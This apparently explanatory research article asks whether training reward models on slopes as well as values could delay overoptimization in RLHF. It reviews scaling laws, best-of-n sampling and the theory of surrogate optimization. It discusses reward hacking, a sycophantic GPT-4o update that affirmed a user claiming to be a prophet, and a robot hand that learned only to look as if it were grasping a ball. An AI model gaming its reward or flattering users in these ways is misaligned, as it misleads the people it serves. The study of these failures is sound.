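# Does fitting derivatives as well as values make learned reward models harder to overoptimize?

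## Reward models, overoptimization and slope labels

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an output, such as a chatbot's answer, by predicting how people would judge it. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive, while a computer can score millions of answers and steer a language model toward high-scoring ones. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Because the scores are only predictions, they can keep rising while the answers get worse if the search for high-scoring answers goes on long enough. Researchers call this overoptimization.

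Engineers face a similar problem when they design a wing. Simulating the airflow over every candidate shape would take too much computation, so they train a faster substitute, called a surrogate, on a limited number of simulations and use it to search for the best shape. A reward model is also a surrogate, with human judgment in place of the simulator. Engineers often train their surrogates on both values and slopes, which in this case are the drag of each shape and how the drag changes as the shape changes. Adding slopes tends to improve the designs they find. It is less obvious that this would work for reward models, because people who judge answers do not supply slopes.

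### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually show an annotator two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn these preference comparisons into scores they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

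If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the formula's probability for the annotator's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B.

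The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant offset also leaves the ranking of answers intact, so anyone picking the top-scoring answer will pick the same one.

Developers commonly optimize against a reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model (the "policy") writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer updates the policy step by step to make high-scoring answers more likely.

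Both methods move the policy away from where it started, and researchers measure how far with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL distance. It is the sum over all possible answers y of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the original. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the original policy chose between two answers by coin flip and the optimized one always gives the first, the KL distance is log 2, or about 0.69. Researchers long used the expression log n − (n−1)/n for the KL distance of best-of-n, which comes to about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is an upper bound and can be far off. In the coin-flip case, the real distance never exceeds 0.69 for any n. The expression is close for long texts, where the policy hardly ever writes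 the same answer twice.

### The rise and the fall

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a three-answer example of overoptimization. A policy gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but puts the rare bad one on top. A single sample has an average quality of 0.74. Best-of-4 raises that to 0.84, mostly because it selects the mediocre answer less often. With best-of-100, the bad answer appears among the samples 87% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so average quality drops to 0.47.

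Measuring the same thing in a real language model would require people to judge an enormous number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimized policies against them and scored the results with the gold model. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

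Two simple curves fitted the true reward R. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance,

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast true reward climbs at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. True reward peaks at α²/4β when d = α/2β, where the derivative α − 2βd is zero. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL distance of d² = 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. The whole gain is gone at d = 5, although reaching that point by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples. For the reinforcement learning curve, setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1).

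Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. They also found that larger reward models had a smaller β and that more comparisons helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Subtracting a multiple of the KL distance from the reward, a common precaution, worked like early stopping, because the policy moved along the same curve but stopped sooner. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance than best-of-n, so d is only fair for comparing runs of the same method.

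### What later work changed

The hump also appears with direct alignment algorithms, which skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of these algorithms on policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging summaries of Reddit posts. Win rates again rose and then fell, and many runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results, but a parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the shape.

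*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four patterns under increasing optimization: true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. Which one occurs depends on how the reward model's errors relate to its high scores. A better reward model might therefore eliminate the turning point.

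Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for how much additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that peak true reward grows roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. For their smallest reward model, log M fits nearly as well, but anything that grows as fast as √M fits much worse. By their theory, the KL distance a developer can safely allow also grows only with the logarithm of the data. Such steeply diminishing returns from ordinary labels are a reason to consider a different kind of label.

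Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reliably predict what happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning first and some by answering at once. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the answer-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak on the gold judge's rating scale. When judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models,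 does predict best-of-n results well, but for reinforcement learning it also matters whether the policy and the reward model descend from the same base model.

### Scarce, missing and wrong labels

A reward model can be wrong because it has too few labels near the data, no labels where the optimizer ends up, or mistaken labels.

Scarce labels leave noise in the scores, and an optimizer selects for noise along with quality. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in score is real. Under those assumptions, noise slows the gain in true reward but never reverses it. Errors with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common, are more dangerous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high score at almost no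 KL distance from the original policy while doing no better on true reward. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to missing labels. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the optimizer will keep lengthening answers after that stops being true. Rafailov and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose two annotators disagree about answers 1 and 2, and nobody labels answer 3. A policy that always gives answer 3 then satisfies the DPO training objective as well as one that splits its probability between answers 1 and 2.

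The obvious remedy is to label the outputs that the optimizer produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, each time labelling the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model. Overoptimization shrank, but the gains tailed off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained in every setup tested. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, so some of the improvement may have come from having more labels rather than from which answers were labelled.

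Experiments with a gold model cannot show the effect of wrong labels, since the gold model is right by definition. Human labels can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it affirmed a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that gives too much weight to supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour. Random mistakes are much less serious because they average out over many comparisons, whereas a reward model learns a consistent mistake as if it were true. When Aouad and colleagues drew their labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, a third of them came out reversed, and the same slow growth persisted.

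### What a slope label adds

Suppose the quality of an answer depended only on its length x, in hundreds of words, and followed f(x) = 6x − x². Quality would rise to 9 at 300 words and then decline. A value label measures the function at one input, such as 5 at 100 words or 8 at 200. The straight line through those two points keeps rising, so an optimizer that follows it to 500 words reaches a predicted quality of 17 but a true quality of 5.

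A slope label measures how the function changes as the input changes. Here the slope is 4 at 100 words and 2 at 200, so each extra word adds less than the one before. The simplest curve that fits all four labels is the true parabola, and a search on it stops at 300 words. Fitting a model to both values and slopes is called Sobolev training. With many inputs, the function has a slope along each one, and the gradient is the vector of these slopes. A slope label can be the whole gradient or its component in one direction.

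Slope labels could clearly help where labels are scarce, because they add information at points the developer already labels. They can help only partly where labels are missing. The slopes at 100 and 200 words gave the right answer at 300 because the function is smooth; if readers lost patience abruptly at 250 words, no slope measured at 200 would reveal it. In the extreme case, described by the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the reward of each response is an independent random draw, so one response carries no information about its neighbours and there are no slopes to measure. Their formula fits well, which gives some reason to worry that slopes would help less in practice, but real rewards cannot be that jagged, because their reward models improved answers to prompts outside their training data. Slopes do not correct wrong labels. If annotators overrate flattery, the slope of their approval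 points toward more flattery, and learning that slope accurately will lead to flattery faster.

In the parabola example, a third value label, at 300 words, would have identified the curve just as well as the slopes did. A useful comparison therefore holds labelling cost equal and tests whether spending part of a fixed budget on slope labels, instead of all of it on value labels, makes the turning point come later or raises the peak in true reward.

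A change that delays the turning point can also lower the peak. In the best-of-n curve, moving from α = 1 and β = 0.2 to α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 delays the turning point from d = 2.5 to d = 3 but lowers the peak from 1.25 to 0.9. A developer who knows when to stop would want the higher peak, while one who cannot measure true reward during optimization might prefer the later turning point. Best-of-n and the usual forms of reinforcement learning use the reward model's scores and never compute its slopes, so slope labels would help there only if they made the scores better.

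## Training a model on values and slopes together

Developers normally train a neural network by adjusting its parameters until its value errors on the training data are small. Sobolev training penalizes slope errors as well. If f is the true function, m is the network and w is a weight that the developer chooses, the penalty at a training input x is

(m(x) − f(x))² + w‖∇m(x) − ∇f(x)‖².

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, and ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared gaps in all input directions. The Sobolev loss averages this penalty over the training inputs. The name comes from Sobolev spaces, in which the distance between two functions depends on their derivatives as well as their values.

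### One training step

Neural-network training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. Sobolev training also needs the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Each step starts with a forward pass that computes m(x), followed by a backward pass from output to input that computes ∇m(x). The step then calculates the loss from these results, backpropagates through both passes to get the gradient for the parameters, and moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

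In the earlier example, quality depends on length as f(x) = 6x − x². A model m(x) = ax + bx² with a = 4 and b = 0 correctly predicts a quality of 8 at 200 words, so training on that value alone would change nothing. But the model's slope there, a + 2bx, is 4, and the slope label is 2. With w = 1, the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4, and its derivatives are 4 with respect to a and 16 with respect to b. Subtracting 0.01 times each derivative gives a = 3.96 and b = −0.16, so the line starts to bend downward. The loss falls to 2.26, although the predicted quality drops to 7.28. Further steps correct the prediction and lead to a = 6 and b = −1, so the model recovers the true curve from a single labelled input.

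The extra backward pass makes each step slower, but the network itself can stay the same. Gradients are harder to add to Gaussian processes, an older kind of surrogate. Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2018), in *A Batched Scalable Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization Algorithm*, report that doing so takes on the order of K³N³ computation for N points in K dimensions, and they switched to a network with a Sobolev loss.

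The choice of activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit, also matters. The ReLU function, max(0, z), makes the network piecewise linear, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps at the boundaries. The slope error then gives a direct signal for making a piece steeper or flatter, but not for moving a boundary. Smooth functions such as SiLU, z/(1 + e^−z), avoid this problem, but they are not strictly necessary for fitting first derivatives. Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* that a large enough ReLU network can match a smooth function and its first derivatives as closely as desired. Fitting second derivatives does require a smooth activation, because a ReLU network's second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

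### Random projections and the weight

If a network has many outputs, such as a probability for each move in a game, each output has its own gradient. Together these gradients form a matrix, the Jacobian, which can take a lot of computation. Czarnecki and colleagues use stochastic Sobolev training to avoid computing the whole matrix. At each step they draw a random vector of length 1 and compare only the projections of the network's Jacobian and the target's Jacobian onto it. Over many steps, these comparisons cover the whole matrix. A reward model has a single output, so one backward pass gives its whole gradient, but projections are still useful when a slope label covers only one direction.

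Projecting slope errors onto random vectors of length 1 weakens the slope term as the number of inputs, d, grows, because the squared projection is on average only 1/d of the full squared error. In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in simulations with 200 to 2,000 inputs, where the results approached those of training on values alone. Using vectors of length √d removes the 1/d factor.

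The right weight also depends on the units. If the example above measured length in words instead of hundreds of words, every slope would be 100 times smaller and every squared slope error 10,000 times smaller, so w would have to be 10,000 times larger to have the same effect. Dai (2022), in *Nonparametric Estimation via Partial Derivatives*, suggests setting w to the variance of the noise in the value labels divided by the variance of the noise in the slope labels. If the standard deviations are 1 and 2, w is 1/4. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), a badly chosen weight can slow training and make the final model less accurate.

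### The 2017 experiments

Czarnecki and colleagues tested the method in three settings where they could compute exact slopes. In the first, they fitted ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 units to seven standard test functions for optimization algorithms, using 20, 100 or 10,000 points. Sobolev training gave much lower errors on new points than training on values alone for six of the seven functions. The advantage was greatest with few points but persisted with 10,000. The exception was Ackley's function, whose surface is covered in ripples. Training on values alone worked better for this function until the data were dense enough to capture the ripples, because even an exact slope on the side of a ripple can be a poor guide to the overall trend.

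Both networks in each comparison trained on the same number of points. For a function of two variables, the Sobolev network therefore had three numbers per point, the value and two slopes, while the other network had only the value. The results show that slopes contain useful information, but not that they are more useful than an equal number of extra values.

The second experiment was policy distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. The large networks played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Czarnecki and colleagues trained the small networks to match the large ones' move probabilities and, through random projections, the slopes of the log-probabilities with respect to the screen image. On states from playthroughs left out of training, the small networks trained with slopes imitated the large ones more closely than those trained without them.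 The difference was small in Pong, where the choice of move hardly matters while the ball is far away. The researchers measured imitation, not game scores.

The third experiment is the closest to optimizing against a reward model, because one network updated its parameters by following the slopes of another. Normally, updating the lower layers of an image classifier requires a backward pass through all the layers above. Czarnecki and colleagues split the classifier into parts and placed a small surrogate network at each split to predict the final loss from the activations there. The layers below then used the surrogate's gradient, called a synthetic gradient, in place of the true one. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on test images.

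| Task | Surrogate trained on slopes only | Values only | Both | True gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, three surrogates | 88.5% | 93.2% | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| ImageNet, one surrogate | 57.9% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, three surrogates | 28.3% | 65.7% | 66.5% | 75.0% |

Adding slopes to value-only training improved results by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, though it also made them more consistent from run to run. Surrogates trained on values alone already had slopes good enough to train a classifier. Adding values to slope-only training helped far more, which suggests that slope labels shouldn't replace value labels.

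Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They trained a network on the points that an optimizer had already visited and used it to propose further steps, keeping a step only if it improved the true function enough. With slopes in the loss, 70% of the proposed steps passed this check, compared with 15% without them. Bian and Xie's explanation is that a network trained only on values can curve between the points in ways the true function does not. Their network had few points to learn from, while the surrogates in the image classifiers were trained on a steady stream of new examples, which may account for much of the difference in effect.

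### A count in fifty variables

Suppose the true function is a quadratic in 50 variables. It has 1,326 coefficients: one constant, 50 for linear terms, 50 for squares and 1,225 for products of two different variables. Each value label gives one equation, so values alone require 1,326 points. A value and a gradient give 51 numbers per point, and 1,326 divided by 51 is 26, so it looks as if 26 points would be enough.

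They are not enough, because some of the numbers are redundant. For any quadratic, the difference between the values at two points follows from the gradients there:

f(y) − f(x) = ½(∇f(x) + ∇f(y)) · (y − x).

In the example with answer lengths, the slopes of 4 and 2 average 3, which is how much quality rises between 100 and 200 words. The slopes of a quadratic at any two points determine the rise between them in this way, so each pair of points makes one number redundant. With 26 points there are 325 pairs, so only 1,001 of the 1,326 numbers are useful. With 50 points there are 2,550 numbers and 1,225 pairs, which leaves 1,325 useful numbers. Fitting the quadratic takes 1,326, so it needs 51 points.

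Brambilla and Ottaviani's *On the Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem* presents a proof that for polynomials of degree three or higher, the values and gradients at almost any choice of points contain no such redundancy, apart from four small exceptions. A cubic in 50 variables, for example, has 23,426 coefficients, and the values and gradients at 460 points are enough to find them.

How much work this saves depends on how much computation a gradient takes. Engineers who use a simulator can often use the adjoint method to get the whole gradient with about one extra solve. The 51 points for the quadratic then take 102 solves, instead of 1,326 with values alone. Without that method, an engineer could estimate the gradient by changing each variable slightly and running the simulator again. Each point would then take 51 solves, for a total of 2,601, almost twice as many as with values alone. For this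 quadratic, gradients save work only if each takes fewer than 25 extra solves.

The gain comes from getting many numbers out of one measurement. If judging the slope in one direction took a person as much effort as judging a value, this gain would disappear, because each judgment would yield only one number.

### When slopes reduce the data needed

In one dimension, a slope helps a polynomial fit nearly as much as a value does. In *Sparse-grids-like surrogate models enhanced with gradient information*, Bressan, Imperatore and colleagues (2026) compared fitting a polynomial to values alone with fitting one of the same degree to values and slopes at half as many points. With the best placement of points, the worst-case error bound is only twice as large when slopes are used.

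Most functions are not polynomials of known degree, so statisticians ask instead how fast the error falls as the data grow. Hall and Yatchew (2007), in *Nonparametric estimation when data on derivatives are available*, proved that derivative data can make the error fall as fast as it would in a problem with fewer variables. Their largest gains require mixed derivatives, which describe how the slope in one direction changes along other directions. For d variables, a full set contains 2^d numbers per point, including the value itself, which is more than a quadrillion when d is 50.

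Dai showed that gradients alone can be enough if the function has a suitable structure, such as a sum of separate curves, one for each variable. If the curves have two derivatives, cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 takes about 316 times as much data with values alone, but only 100 times as much with gradients. This holds even when the gradient labels contain random noise.

The benefit of fitting slopes varies from function to function. Bressan and colleagues fitted polynomials, with and without slopes, to five formulas with 2 to 11 variables. For the same total computation, slopes reduced the error on three of the formulas over a wide range of computation per slope. On a fourth, a bell-shaped bump, they helped only when there were two variables and each slope took little computation.

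Large neural networks raise a further problem because they usually have many more parameters than training labels. Fisher and colleagues studied a simplified network with random, fixed hidden weights, in which training changes only the output weights. This network is least accurate when it has just enough parameters to fit every label exactly. Slopes count as labels too, so adding k slopes at each of n points moves the least accurate size from n parameters to (k + 1)n. In their main examples, small networks predicted values better with slopes, but somewhat larger ones could do worse because the peak in error had moved to their size. For very large networks, slopes never improved the predicted values, even when they were added without removing any value labels. When the k slopes at a point together took the place of one value label, large networks predicted values better if trained on values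 alone. Slope labels did not always improve even the predicted slopes.

Reward models are large relative to their training data, and even the smallest one that Gao and colleagues trained had far more parameters than comparisons to learn from. But the simplified network that Fisher and colleagues analysed, unlike a real one, cannot learn new features, and in the limit they studied, it captures only the linear part of the target function. They also gave it slopes only in random directions. Their target function varied along a single hidden direction, which one exact, nonzero gradient would have revealed. A network able to learn features might exploit that, so their result is a reason to test slope labels on large models before relying on them, but it does not imply that the labels will fail.

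### Noise in the slope labels

A slope can be estimated from values alone by subtracting two nearby values and dividing by the distance h between their inputs. Bian and Xie note that this multiplies the noise by a factor of 1/h. Suppose the value labels in the answer-length example have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing answers of 200 and 210 words (h = 0.1) gives a slope estimate with a standard deviation of about 7, when the true slope is 2. By Dai's rule, this estimate should get a weight of 0.005. Comparing answers of 200 and 300 words reduces the standard deviation to 0.7, but the estimate averages 1 instead of 2 because the function curves between the two points.

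Bressan and colleagues measured the effect of noise by adding it to the values and slopes of a simple function of two variables. As they added points, the error fell until it reached roughly the larger of the two noise levels. With noise of 0.0001 in the values and 0.01 in the slopes, the error levelled off at about 0.01 when they trained on both, but reached about 0.0001 when they trained on values alone. They weighted values and slopes equally. Dai's rule would have given these slopes a weight of 1/10,000, which would probably have limited the harm from the noisy slopes but might not have eliminated it. The polynomials they fitted with slopes had more coefficients than there were value labels (35 against 13 on one grid), and so depended on the slopes for the rest.

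Large networks may tolerate random noise better. In the theory of Fisher and colleagues, a network with many more parameters than labels can fit noisy values and slopes exactly and still predict new values well if the noise is not too strong. Its predicted slopes are more sensitive to noise than its predicted values.

Slope labels can also be inaccurate without random noise. Bressan and colleagues simulated fluid seeping through a porous material and predicted the total flow across one side. When the material consisted of six fixed blocks, the simulator's slopes were at least as accurate as its values, and slope training worked better. In a second version, the material had three layers with movable boundaries, and the slopes were typically 10 to 100 times less accurate than the values. Training on values kept improving as the researchers added points, while slope training soon stalled. The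 slope errors came from the simulator's coarse mesh, so running it at more points did not remove them.

Dai's results have a similar limit. They allow slope labels to be noisy and even correlated, but the average error must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of labels n grows. Random disagreement among annotators could meet that condition, but a bias they all share would not.

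## Why slope error misleads an optimizer, and how far slope labels help

Gradient ascent searches for a high score by repeatedly moving the input a short way along the surrogate's gradient, recomputed at each new input. It uses only the surrogate's slopes, so a surrogate with nearly perfect values but poor slopes can send the search the wrong way.

### When true reward can fall

Let f be the true reward and m the surrogate. If the search follows ∇m in very small steps, the surrogate's score rises at the rate ‖∇m‖². The true reward changes at the rate ∇f · ∇m, the inner product of the two gradients. Write the surrogate's gradient as ∇m = ∇f + ε, where ε is the slope error. Then

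∇f · ∇m = ‖∇f‖² + ∇f · ε ≥ ‖∇f‖(‖∇f‖ − ‖ε‖).

The right-hand side is positive whenever the slope error is smaller in magnitude than the true gradient, so true reward can fall only where the error is at least as large as the gradient.

The condition also holds for finite steps, provided they are not too long. Suppose the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and each step moves the input by λ∇m, with λ no greater than 1/L. Each step then raises the true reward by at least (λ/2)(‖∇f‖² − ‖ε‖²).

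Optimization researchers have long used a condition of this kind. Berahas, Cao and Scheinberg (2019), in *Global Convergence Rate Analysis of a Generic Line Search Algorithm with Noise*, call it the norm condition and require the slope error to be at most θ times the true slope, for a small enough θ. *Worst-case convergence analysis of inexact gradient and Newton methods* (2017) makes the same assumption but allows any θ below 1. When θ is one half, the estimated and true gradients point at most 30 degrees apart.

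Berahas and colleagues prove that the search still gets close to an optimum when the condition fails on some steps, provided that it holds with high enough probability at every step, regardless of what happened on earlier ones. A reward model that overrates flattery does not meet that requirement, because it gives the same wrong slope each time. Their search also measures the function after every step, with limited noise, and rejects steps that do not help enough, which a developer who has only a reward model can't do.

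A large slope error is not always harmful. In the answer-length example, the line through the values at 100 and 200 words has a slope of 3 everywhere, while the true slope is 6 − 2x. The slope error exceeds the true slope beyond 225 words, but quality keeps rising until 300 words because both slopes are positive. With several inputs, the error may lie in a direction that has no effect on true reward. If the true gradient is (1, 0) and the surrogate's is (1, 3), true reward rises as fast as it would with no error. But the search travels about three times as far for the same gain, which matters if it is moving away from the data.

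*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) decides when to stop optimizing using the angle between the whole surrogate and true reward functions, rather than between their local gradients. A developer who can put an upper bound on this angle can calculate a stopping point that protects against the worst case within that bound. If the surrogate is better than the worst case, stopping there may give up some true reward.

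### Where the search stops

Gradient ascent comes to rest at a stationary point of the surrogate, where ∇m = 0. The slope error there is exactly as long as the true gradient, because ε = −∇f. The cost in true reward depends on the shape of f. Suppose f is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. Let x be the stopping point, x* the true optimum, r the distance between them and e the length of the slope error at x. Then

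f(x*) − f(x) ≤ ∇f(x) · (x* − x) − (c/2)r² ≤ er − (c/2)r².

The last expression is largest when r = e/c, which gives

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ e²/2c.

*Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization* (Gong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves this bound and also shows that the stopping point is at most e/c from the optimum. Their version allows limits on the input, such as a minimum wing thickness.

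The bound is proportional to e², so halving the slope error cuts the largest possible shortfall to a quarter. The bound does not depend on the value error. In the answer-length example, where c = 2, a surrogate of 6.5x − x² peaks at 325 words instead of 300. Its score there is 1.6 too high, but its slope is off by only 0.5, and true quality is only 0.06 below its maximum.

This also limits how much an optimizer can lose by overshooting. If the slope error is at most e everywhere, true reward can fall only where the true slope is e or less. If the true reward is strongly concave with constant c, every such point is within e²/(2c) of the best true reward.

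Real rewards may have several peaks or long plateaus, in which case a small true slope does not indicate a good result. For example, x·exp(−x) has a slope of only −0.0004 at x = 10, but its value there is 0.0005, compared with 0.37 at its peak. Gong and colleagues also point out that slope errors can create optima in the surrogate that the true function does not have.

### Small value errors can hide large slope errors

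Yao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Informed Fourier Neural Operator*, give an example of such false optima. Here the aim is to find the lowest point instead of the highest. The true function is x² between −1 and 1, and the surrogate is

x² + sin(kπx)/k.

The value error is at most 1/k, so it shrinks toward zero as k grows. The slope error is π·cos(kπx), which reaches π however large k is. The true slope, 2x, is at most 2 in magnitude, so the surrogate's slope has the wrong sign somewhere in every ripple, and the surrogate has k local minima spread across the interval.

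With k = 100, the surrogate's values are accurate to within 0.01, but a search that starts at 0.9 and follows the surrogate downhill in small steps gets stuck within 0.02 of its start, at a true value of about 0.8. An optimizer that compares values across the whole interval finds a point where x² is at most 0.01. This is because the surrogate equals 0 at x = 0, so its lowest value is 0 or less, and the true value there can be at most 0.01 higher.

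An optimizer that finds the surrogate's global optimum falls short of the true optimum by at most twice the largest value error, because the surrogate can score the best input too low by up to that error and the chosen input too high by up to the same amount. The same bound holds for best-of-n sampling, but there it depends only on the largest value error among the n answers, and ripples in the surrogate between them have no effect. In the earlier three-answer example, the reward model scores the good answer 0.28 too low and the bad one 0.24 too high. Choosing the bad answer over the good one loses 0.5 in true quality, close to the limit of 0.56.

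Yao and colleagues warn that neural surrogates tend to introduce false minima, and they prove two results about what it takes to avoid them. Their surrogates predict the full output of a simulator, such as a flow field, and a formula turns this output into the quantity to minimize. The slope of that quantity depends on both the predicted output and its derivatives, so the error in the output, E₀, and the error in its derivatives, E₁, both affect it.

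Proposition 2.1 shows that the true slope at any stationary point of the surrogate is at most a multiple of E₀ + E₁ + E₀E₁, even without convexity. The multiple depends on the problem and on the size of the input, the output and its derivative at that point. Proposition 2.2 assumes that the true objective is strongly convex (the counterpart of strong concavity for minimization) and applies to a ball around the true minimum. Any stationary point of the surrogate inside the ball lies within a multiple of the same sum from the true minimum. If both errors are small enough throughout the ball, the surrogate also has at least one local minimum inside it. A search that starts outside the ball could still get stuck before reaching it.

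A reward model predicts the score directly, with no formula in between, so only its slope error affects where a gradient search stops.

### How errors build up over many steps

A search often ends before it reaches a stationary point. Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, compare two searches that start at the same input and take n steps of size λ, one following the surrogate's gradient and the other the true gradient. Let ℓ be the steepest true slope, and let L again be the most that the true gradient can change per unit of distance. By their Theorem 3.2, the true rewards at the two endpoints differ by at most

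nλℓ(1 + λL)^(n−1) × (largest slope error).

The proof tracks the distance between the two searches. Each step on the surrogate adds a displacement of up to λ times the slope error. Every later step can multiply that displacement by up to 1 + λL, because the true gradient differs between the two positions. At the end, each unit of displacement can change the true reward by up to ℓ. Summing over all n steps gives the bound.

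Suppose ℓ and L are both 1, the largest slope error is 0.1 and the step size λ is 0.01. The bound is 0.27 after 100 steps, but 72 after 500, which is too loose to be useful. If the developer keeps λ at or below 1/n for a search of n steps, the bound stays under ℓe^L times the slope error for any n, because the steps get shorter as their number grows. Hoang and colleagues note that such small steps have a drawback, since a search that barely moves is sure to match a true-gradient search that barely moves, but neither gets near the optimum.

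Theorem 3.2 refers to the largest slope error over the whole input space, which a developer cannot measure. Its proof needs only the slope error at the inputs that the surrogate search visits, and the bound of Gong and colleagues likewise depends only on the slope error at the stopping point. But the optimizer determines which inputs those are, while training reduces slope error only at the inputs in the training data. Low slope error on held-out data from the same source as the training data therefore does not show that the error will be low where the search ends.

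### What surrogates do outside their data

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ReLU networks on several curved functions and examined their predictions beyond the training range. Along any direction from the origin, the predictions became nearly straight lines almost as soon as they left the data, and a straight-line fit explained more than 99% of their variation. They also proved that the slope in very wide two-layer networks approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. A search that leaves the data along a rising line therefore has no peak at which to stop.

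A slope label can correct a network's slope at the edge of the data, but the architecture largely determines what the network predicts beyond it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks on x² between −3 and 3. A ReLU network that leaves this range with the correct slope of 6 continues along the line 6x − 9, so it predicts 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Smooth activations do not necessarily help. A network with the GELU activation, a close relative of SiLU, predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. A network with the sigmoid activation, whose output is bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

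Rocha and colleagues claim unbounded growth only for networks without normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. They cite Kang and colleagues, who found that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs drifted toward a constant as the inputs became less familiar. Reward models are usually built on language models with normalization layers, so their scores may well level off. This is only partly reassuring, because Kang and colleagues studied shifts in the data, whereas an optimizer searches for the unfamiliar inputs that score highest.

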